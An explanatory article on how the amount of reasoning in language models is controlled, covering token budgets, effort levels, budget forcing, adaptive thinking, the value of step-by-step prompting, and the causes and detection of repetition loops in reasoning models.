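The bluntest way to control the length of a chain of thought is to limit the total tokens in the response. If the model reaches the limit while still thinking, the user may pay for the reasoning and get no answer. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with its models.

A thinking budget applies only to the chain of thought. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers could set a budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens, although Google Cloud says the model may not keep to it exactly. For Qwen3, a program outside the model enforces the budget. When the chain reaches the limit, the program adds a sentence about having limited time and closes the thinking section, and the model answers from the reasoning it has. Qwen's developers reported that they hadn't trained the model to answer from unfinished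 reasoning, but it could do so after learning to answer with full and empty thinking sections.

Google and Anthropic have since moved from token budgets to named levels. Google describes the levels in Gemini 3 as relative allowances, and Claude Opus 4.7 and the Claude 5 models reject requests that contain a token budget. Levels are easier to choose, since a user rarely knows in advance how many tokens a problem needs. In gpt-oss, a level is a line of text, and OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains when the line specifies a higher level. Settings in closed models may work similarly, but their developers disclose little about the training.

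Anthropic's *Thinking* describes separate settings for thinking and effort. The thinking setting determines whether Claude can reason before it answers. The effort setting guides how much work Claude puts into the whole response, including how often and how deeply it thinks. Because effort is only guidance, Anthropic advises developers who need a firm limit on spending to cap total tokens as well.

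ngrok's *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026) describes a small test that shows how much the reasoning level can change the cost. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon received a piece of faulty code five times at each of three levels and found the bug in all 15 runs.

| Level | Cost of 1,000 such answers at the introductory price | Thinking tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.10 to $1.20 | None |
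| Medium | $3.30 to $6.00 | 222 to 485 |
| High | $28 to $37 | 2,723 to 3,545 |

On average, the same answer cost about 28 times as much at the high level as at the low one. The bug was easy, and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash also found it every time, so the test can't show how much the extra thinking helps on a hard problem.

### s1: ending the thinking or adding "Wait"

A program can also lengthen a chain of thought. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *s1* (2025) with a model that had learned to write long chains from only 1,000 examples. They selected the questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and a Gemini model wrote the reasoning for each. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised it to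 only 36.7%.

They then controlled the length with a method they called budget forcing. To shorten a chain, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, and the model has to answer. To lengthen one, the program replaces the model's own end marker with "Wait". If the model had finished the school problem with 834 x 2 = 1,668, the added word might lead it to calculate that two-thirds of 1,668 is 1,112, not 834, and try again.

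Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. This small difference is weak evidence about the value of the extra thinking. The gains also levelled off, and adding "Wait" too often made the model repeat itself.

When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" in the middle of a base model's reasoning, its accuracy fell. Budget forcing may have avoided this drop because it adds the word only when the model is about to stop, and because the s1 model had learned from examples how to continue after such a word.

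### Models that decide for themselves

A developer's requests may range from trivial to very hard, but a fixed level applies the same general guidance to all of them. Many models therefore adjust their reasoning to each question. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude as evaluating each request and deciding whether to think and how much. The effort level influences that decision. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Claude almost always thinks at the high level and may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels.

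Anthropic doesn't explain how it trains this behaviour, but researchers have published methods of their own. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on how hard each problem is. First, a reference model attempts every training problem several times. This gives two numbers for each problem: α, which is 0.9 times the share of attempts that succeeded, and τ, the average length of an attempt. The reward for a new response is

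r = V × (1 + λδ) − α

where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and δ sets the size of a bonus for efficiency. If the model answers directly, λ is 1. If it thinks first and its response has T tokens,

λ = exp(−αT / τ)

A wrong answer earns no bonus, however short it is. Among right answers, length costs far more on easy problems than on hard ones:

| Response with a right answer | λ if the reference model always succeeds | λ if it succeeds 10% of the time |
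|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Thinking, average length | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Thinking, twice the average length | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The starting model was a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to think before answering. Without intervention, it might rarely have answered directly, leaving it little chance to learn when a direct answer was enough. So during training, a program randomly chose whether the model would think or answer directly, with equal probability, and the algorithm corrected for this when it updated the model. After training, the model made the choice itself.

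On MATH-500, the model thought first in about 20% of its responses to the easiest problems and more than 70% of its responses to the hardest. Its average response length on the easiest problems fell from 1,199 tokens to 619. The next table compares it with its starting model and two others trained on the same problems: DeepScaleR-Preview, which used ordinary reinforcement learning, and AdaptThink, which learned only whether to think. GSM-Plus contains altered versions of school-level problems.

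| Model | GSM-Plus, pass@3 | Tokens | AIME 2024, pass@3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% | 716 | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

Shim and colleagues highlight the AIME result, where the model used 27.9% fewer tokens than its starting model and solved more problems. But the model reasoned on every AIME problem, so none of that saving came from skipping reasoning. DeepScaleR-Preview also did about as well with fewer tokens, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning could account for much of the improvement.

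The results favor the method more on GSM-Plus, where it matched DeepScaleR-Preview with 23% fewer tokens, though it still used 78% more than its starting model. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version saved tokens on MATH-500 but used more on AIME. Training a model to decide when to reason can therefore increase its total reasoning if the original model reasoned too little.

### Settings in late 2026

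Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests to turn reasoning off. The table shows the settings for some current models. The Gemini 4 Carbon row comes from ngrok, which resells access to the model, and the Qwen4-Max row comes from Ariel and colleagues, who don't give its default. The other rows come from the developers' own documentation, including Google's *Gemini thinking*.

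| Model | Default | Settings | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | On, adaptive | Effort levels | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | On, adaptive | Effort levels | Only thinking before the response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On, adaptive | Effort levels, or off | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | On | Effort levels | No |
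| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | Effort levels from low upwards | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | Low, medium, high | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | Low, medium, high | No off setting |
| Qwen4-Max | – | Reasoning mode on or off | Yes |

The finding holds for all three companies. Carbon counts as a flagship because Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) introduces it as the company's strongest model. Some other developers have made the same choice. Tinfoil lists the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always using reasoning, at the maximum level by default.

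Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't think unless a developer turns thinking on. Claude Opus 5 thinks by default but lets developers turn thinking off at high effort or below, and Opus 5.5 rejects requests to turn it off. OpenAI still suggests setting reasoning effort to "none" for some GPT-5.5 uses that need a fast response.

One reason may be that models trained to think behave less predictably when thinking is off. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 without thinking occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the surrounding program doesn't run it. Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for output in a particular data format.

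A model may still answer without reasoning even when users can't turn its reasoning off. Carbon used no thinking tokens in ngrok's five runs at the low level, and Claude can skip thinking on a simple request. But users of these flagships can no longer insist on a direct answer. Current Claude models also hide the text of their reasoning by default. An empty thinking section in the response shows that the model has reasoned, and Anthropic still charges for the hidden tokens.

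## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning still help?

"Let's think step by step" worked in 2022 because models often answered without reasoning first. By early 2023, that was changing. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 12 sets of questions that Kojima and colleagues had used. One question described a tower of 32 blocks, with 4 blue, twice as many yellow and the rest red. Given only the question, GPT-3 answered that 16 were red. ChatGPT set up an equation without being told to and got the correct answer, 20.

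The researchers tried three prompts: the question alone, the question with the 2022 cue for a direct answer, and the question with "Let's think step by step". These are some of ChatGPT's scores:

| Test | Question only | Direct-answer cue | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.8% | 79.0% | 96.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.8% | 44.0% | 74.4% |
| AddSub | 87.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.2% | 74.0% | 68.3% |
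| Tracking swapped objects | 27.7% | 30.7% | 58.9% |
| Last letters of four names | 2.6% | 1.0% | 70.4% |

Adding the step-by-step instruction to the question raised ChatGPT's score by four points on MultiArith, but made little difference or lowered the score on the other five arithmetic sets. On GSM8K, the instruction scored 30.4 points higher than the direct-answer cue, almost exactly the gain it had produced for text-davinci-002 a year earlier. Written reasoning still improved the score by about 30 points, but ChatGPT now produced it without the instruction.

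On less familiar tasks, ChatGPT did need to be told to think step by step. Asked about three players who swapped balls, it immediately gave the wrong colour for one player's ball. With the instruction, it followed the swaps and got that player's ball right, but lost track of another player's.

Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on these arithmetic problems together with step-by-step instructions. Their evidence is indirect, because OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training included GSM8K practice problems but had not said the same of ChatGPT. Training on worked solutions to other arithmetic problems could have produced the same behavior.

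### Reasoning models and the Wharton tests

In a 2025 Wharton report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the step-by-step instruction on reasoning models as well. They compared it with a request for only the answer and with the question alone. According to Ariel and colleagues, Meincke's team asked each question 25 times per condition, which reduces the influence of a single lucky or unlucky response.

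Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models, which write a chain of thought anyway. Any extra reasoning it prompts takes time and computation.

### When worked examples get in the way

Prompts with worked examples can now do worse than prompts without them. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on GSM8K, using prompts with one to 16 solved problems from the benchmark's practice set. The table compares each model's best result from these prompts with its scores without examples.

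| Model | Worked examples, best result | Question only | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost almost ten points when it had to follow human-written example solutions. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to distraction, since the model has to copy an unfamiliar style and format while solving the problem. To test this, they replaced the human-written examples with Mathstral's own solutions. Its score recovered to between 81.6% and 83.6%, so the style of the examples seems to have caused most of the drop.

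The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's highest score with human-written examples, but the paper's results include 87.6%, only one point below Qwen's score with the question alone. The scoring method can also easily distort such comparisons. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers prompted it to restate the final answer from the same solutions.

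"Let's think step by step" still helped all three models, adding about two points for Mathstral and Qwen and 14 for Llama, which sometimes gave an answer before working it out. In a problem about mixing drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", then calculated the correct total of 15, but still ended with a wrong answer. The researchers put the sentence at the start of the response, where it replaces the premature answer.

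They expect that models will eventually do best with no instruction at all, but these results don't show that yet. All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

### Two ways to get a direct answer

To measure the benefit of reasoning, researchers need to know how well a model does without it. In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. They therefore measured the benefit against two different baselines:

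- For a requested answer, they asked for the final answer without any working and let the model write what it liked.
- For a forced answer, they made the same request but used the method described earlier, starting the reply themselves and cutting it off after 16 tokens.

One question involved dividing 10 by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation of how to divide by a fraction. Its forced answer was 12 tokens long and wrong. When asked to think step by step, it wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly.

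The main comparison used 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters and 24 versions of each prompt. As their earlier results on switches showed, many models reasoned even when asked to answer directly. On GSM8K, the share of these answers longer than 16 tokens ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Larger models did not always have a higher share. In a further test, it was 41% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but close to 0% for a 675-billion-parameter Mistral model.

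The extra text improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, forced answers 17.7%, and step-by-step answers 46.9%. The baseline of requested answers therefore already included much of the benefit of chain of thought.

The two measurements can differ widely, as they did for Qwen4-Max, the commercial flagship. With the model's reasoning mode off, step-by-step prompting raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. Even when asked for the answer alone, the model had answered 79% of the questions at length.

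### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

Suppose long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones. With C for step-by-step accuracy, F for forced accuracy and w for the share of long answers, requested accuracy is then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and the gain over requested answers is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

So to estimate that gain, Ariel and colleagues multiply the gain over forced answers by the share of short answers. Here is how it works for two imaginary models:

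| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Forced accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Gain over forced answers | 40 points | 20 points |
| Share of requested answers that are long | 80% | 0% |
| Estimated gain over requested answers | 8 points | 20 points |

Model A benefits more from reasoning than Model B, but Model B appears to benefit more if the baseline is a requested answer. Switching the baseline reversed the order for 20% of pairs of real models on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some reversals involved tiny differences, but on MATH-500 the order also reversed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines.

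For Qwen4-Max, the correction gives 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Among the 406 pairs of open models, it reduced the number ranked in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring program also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

It failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many answers are long names, so a response can exceed 16 tokens without containing any reasoning. Chain of thought also added little on these questions, so even small differences in the baseline were enough to reorder the models.

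Forcing an answer by writing the start of a model's reply can change more than how much the model reasons. One Qwen model rarely wrote out its working when asked for an answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked and 50.7% when forced. The method also doesn't work with current Claude models, because Anthropic stopped letting developers write the start of the final reply as of the Claude 4.6 generation.

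### Whether reasoning helps and whether asking for it helps

Earlier studies often treated these as one question, but they require different comparisons. The examples in this table come from the MATH-500 results for Qwen4-Max and the GSM8K results for the other models:

| Baseline for "Let's think step by step" | What the difference measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | The benefit of written reasoning | Qwen4-Max: +16.0 points |
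| Request for the answer only | The benefit of asking for reasoning instead of a bare answer | Qwen4-Max: +2.7 points |
| Question with no instruction | The benefit of adding the sentence to an ordinary question | Llama: +14.1; Mathstral: +2.3; ChatGPT: −1.4 |

A small difference in the last row can mean either that reasoning doesn't help or that the model already reasons without being asked. ChatGPT scored much lower when cued to answer directly, which suggests that it already reasons on arithmetic.

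The choice of baseline also affects which models appear to benefit most. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers rose by about one point for every extra point of forced accuracy, so stronger models benefited more from reasoning. The gain over requested answers hardly rose. The Wharton finding that older and smaller models benefit most may therefore partly reflect that newer models reason even when asked not to.

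The best baseline depends on the purpose. A company that plans to ask its models for short answers should compare them under that request. In a simulation where such a company chose a third of the open models to use step-by-step prompting, choosing by forced gains instead of requested gains lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.1 points per chosen model.

Models with a reasoning mode can still benefit from the instruction when the mode is off. Eight open models averaged 56.6% on GSM8K when asked for only the answer and 95.5% when asked to think step by step. With the mode on, they averaged 84.6%, but 11.4% of those responses reached the 30,720-token limit and were marked wrong. For models that rarely reached the limit, the reasoning mode worked about as well as the instruction on GSM8K and better on MATH-500.

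### What developers advise

For models that reason by default, their makers mostly recommend leaving out the instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, calls it unnecessary and warns that it can hurt performance. The company's newer *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the desired outcome over long ones that prescribe a process. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes no step-by-step instruction in its sample prompts and tells developers to start new projects at medium reasoning effort.

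Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) similarly lists "think step by step in a scratchpad" among instructions that the company's most capable models don't need. Anthropic tested six outdated prompts on a customer-support task with Opus 5.5. One told the model to use a scratchpad, and on three support tickets the model wrote a tool call inside its reasoning and never carried it out. Cleaning up all six prompts cut costs by an average of 9% and raised accuracy by about two points. Those averages include the effects of fixing unrelated faults, such as a retired setting that made the system reject requests, so they don't measure the effect of the scratchpad instruction alone.

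The effort setting also controls thinking more reliably than prompt wording does. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. When Sonnet 5's reasoning is shallow, Anthropic recommends raising the effort level first or, if effort must stay low for speed, adding a sentence that asks the model to think carefully.

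When thinking is off, Anthropic still recommends asking Claude to work through a problem before answering, though some Claude models may decline to write out their reasoning. OpenAI similarly advised that targeted prompts could encourage GPT-5.1 to reason more carefully even with effort set to "none", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra does not.

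Developers disagree more about prompts that spell out the steps. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* suggests giving Gemini explicit steps if its first attempt isn't good enough. Anthropic says that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a handwritten plan. A plan can supply information the model lacks, such as a company's procedure for approving refunds, but it can also commit the model to a worse method than it would have chosen itself.

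## Why do long chains of thought fall into loops?

A reasoning model sometimes gets stuck in a loop. It repeats the same text or steps, usually until it runs out of tokens, and never gives an answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on a 2025 AIME problem. In the problem, the letters A to L are randomly paired, each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and the six words are sorted. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

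The model correctly counted the ways to pair the letters. It then explained several times, in slightly different words, that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. It restated the question, turned to the pairs containing G, and ended up repeating that the word is the same as the sorted pair. It never reached the useful observation that G can't be in the last word if any two letters after G are paired together.

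The researchers had QwQ-32B, OpenThinker3's larger teacher model, continue the text from just before the final loop. It made good progress in all five attempts, while OpenThinker3 looped again in all five of its own.

### Repetition before reasoning models

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this kind of repetition in 2020, when they showed that models such as GPT-2 often produced dull, repetitive text at low temperatures. Later research linked the problem to repetition in the training data. According to Pipis and colleagues, the repetitive output became less severe as models grew and developers improved their instruction-tuning data.

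Reasoning models brought looping back, because their training data contains many passages that restate a fact, check a result or start again. Each of these returns the model to a point it has already reached. In the 2025 tests, Microsoft's instruction-tuned Phi-4 barely looped, while its reasoning version looped in 43% of responses.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When they tried a looser rule of 10 tokens appearing 10 times, nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model used repeatedly.

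| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 37% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, OpenThinker3's teacher | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All the models looped less at higher temperatures. Most looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of the problems and 13% of the time on the easiest third. The Phi-4 models were an exception because they often found the answer and then kept repeating a statement that they would present it in plain text.

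A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. The gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% suggests that loops come from errors in what the student learned. To see how such errors could cause endless repetition, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes a useful new step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the teacher would always take the new step. Now suppose the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, because each is right in one-fifth of the situations that look the same to it.

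With p for the probability of the easy, repeated step and n for the number of options that the student confuses, training minimises the average loss

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability the student gives the easy step and qᵢ the probability it gives option i. The loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each step occurs across the confused situations:

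q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

Each of the five options therefore gets 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, while the easy step keeps 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the easy step, which leads back to the same point, and then picks it again. The same loop would occur if the model confused only three options, since each would get 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, which is still less than 0.3.

Raising the temperature makes a long run of repeats unlikely, if the probabilities stay the same on each return:

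| Temperature | Chance of the easy step | Chance of choosing it ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |

However, the student hasn't learned which step is useful. Even at temperature 1, it takes the right step only 14% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time.

In the artificial task, a transformer had to walk from a starting point to a junction and choose the one branch out of five that led to a goal. The walks in its training data moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to recognise the right one and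 the loops disappeared.

In another version, the training walks also explored some wrong branches. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal about 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature reduces the looping that this kind of error causes, but doesn't correct the error itself.

The letter-pairing problem seems to fit this explanation. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, starting just before the final loop, and had GPT-5 check them for key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's.

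### When the same mistake keeps coming back

A model can also loop while trying to move forward. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. It noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, then repeated this cycle several more times.

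To reproduce this pattern, the researchers changed the artificial task so that all five branches were equally good guesses. A perfect learner would give each a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were typically off by up to 0.05, and these errors persisted from one visit to the next. On 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, it gave the same branch the highest probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, however small its lead, so the model kept returning to branches that had already proved wrong. It reached the goal 44% of the time.

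The model's second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected it, so the model wasn't simply copying its earlier choices.

Because these errors were small, raising the temperature fixed them almost completely. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than the teacher's. Changing the training data also worked. When the example walks were slightly less likely to revisit branches they had already tried, the trained model reached the goal every time with greedy decoding and never repeated a branch.

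### Why a loop is hard to leave

Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that each repetition makes the next one more likely. One possible cause is that some training text repeats many times, so a model learns that repeated text will probably repeat again. Very little such data is needed. When Pipis and colleagues made one in every 1,000 training walks an endless loop, the model's probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

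In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculated how token probabilities affect the chance of escaping a loop. The probability that a loop survives another round is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 20-token loop has a probability of 0.99, the loop survives a round with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and will probably end soon. If each token's probability rises to 0.9999, the loop survives a round 99.8% of the time and lasts about 500 more rounds on average.

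A common sampling setting can remove even this small chance of escape. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, it becomes the only candidate. Chen and Wang repeated short passages up to 200 times in the input of 11 models. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages ended up with no possible exit, depending on the model. An exit always remained when no tokens were removed.

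### LoopBench: number loops and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test meant to provoke loops. It has 700 questions of seven kinds, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles about who is lying. Each prompt also includes an instruction to show every step. A number loop is a repeating string of digits more than 500 tokens long, while a statement loop repeats whole sentences.

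These are some of the results. The researchers ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens. They ran the last three models through the developers' services with default settings.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
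| Qwen3 8B, distilled from a later R1 | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking on | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |

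Number loops occurred in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The number-loop rates may be too high, however. One sample question asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. A correct response would contain 700 zeros, and if the model writes each digit as a separate token, the test would count the response as a loop.

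Duan and colleagues then examined the internal activity of two of the models during statement loops. They used this activity to sort the sentences of each response into 200 groups. The response began cycling through the same few groups before any text repeated exactly. The wording still varied, but the sentences kept expressing similar doubts, such as whether the model had misread the problem or should try a different approach.

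When the model began repeating itself exactly, the entropy of its next-token probabilities suddenly fell to almost zero, and its internal activity became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Its attention was concentrated on the start of the text and the most recent tokens, which by then were all repeats.

### Do size and distillation matter?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less and that distilled students loop more than their teachers, but Duan and colleagues reported no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation.

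The two sets of results on model size agree more than these conclusions suggest. Total looping fell with size among the Qwen models distilled from R1. It stayed flat among the Qwen3 models only because larger models had more number loops but fewer statement loops. The drop in statement loops was smaller at a temperature of 0.1, from 10.3% to 7.6%. The loops in the AIME traces described above are closer to statement loops, so the two studies partly measured different things.

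A third result suggests that smaller models loop more. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept resuming from a point it had already ruled out in 83% of its failed attempts, compared with 52% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

The evidence on distillation is harder to interpret. OpenThinker3-1.5B is much smaller than its teacher, so the gap between them could come from size alone. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 37% of AIME responses, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, looped in only 4%, so size can't be the only cause. The Qwen3 model distilled from a later R1, however, looped about half as often on LoopBench as Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. Distillation therefore doesn't have to cause looping, and the choice of examples and starting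 model probably matters a good deal.

### Loops in released models

Loops were still a practical problem in 2026. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 models often looped when asked for long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations with thinking off, the smallest model looped in seven of eight responses. In one response, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but the model then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. Turning thinking on could make looping more frequent. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking on, and in none with it off.

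Other models have failed in similar ways. In *AgentVQA* (2026), a reasoning model describing a video of someone arranging shapes kept reporting that the person had placed another triangle. Models that only transcribe scanned pages can also loop. Van Strien (2026) reports in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* that 19 of 26 such models got stuck on at least one of 2,165 pages. One of them wrote a sentence about a quick brown fox 1,490 times when given a blank page.

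### Temperature and repetition penalties

Developers of reasoning models commonly recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. On LoopBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped 92% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0, though other sampling settings also changed. But Phi-4-reasoning still looped 48% of the time at 1.0, and number loops remained common for most models.

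Software can also apply a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. But good text repeats tokens too, especially in mathematics and code. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty to one Gemma 4 model, it began making errors in its code. After correctly using the command "writeln!", it switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. In refusals, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". A weaker penalty avoided these errors in their tests.

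A penalty of fixed size may also be too weak to end a loop, because the probability of continuing the loop can keep rising. Chen and Wang studied DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the passage being repeated. To protect formatting, DRY doesn't count matches that run across line breaks, colons or quotation marks, so it can miss loops in tables and lists. They proposed a penalty that instead grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred.

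Five models generated 1,800 responses, mostly structured text such as tables and logs. With default settings, 319 responses looped until they reached the length limit. DRY reduced this to 150, and the new penalty alone reduced it to one. DRY also lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points, while the new penalty kept it at the default level. However, the new penalty interferes when a user wants text repeated.

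### Detecting a loop early

Since statement loops begin with circling in meaning, a program might catch them before the words repeat. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to give each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher when the activity resembles a loop. The program keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. A single odd sentence raises the total only briefly, but a series of them pushes it up. If it stays above a threshold for several sentences, the program raises an alarm.

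Across eight models, this detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition began, typically more than 1,300 tokens in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. That would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are rarer than in the test. If 5% of 1,000 responses looped, a detector with a 76% detection rate and a 28% false-alarm rate would catch 38 loops and interrupt 266 normal responses.

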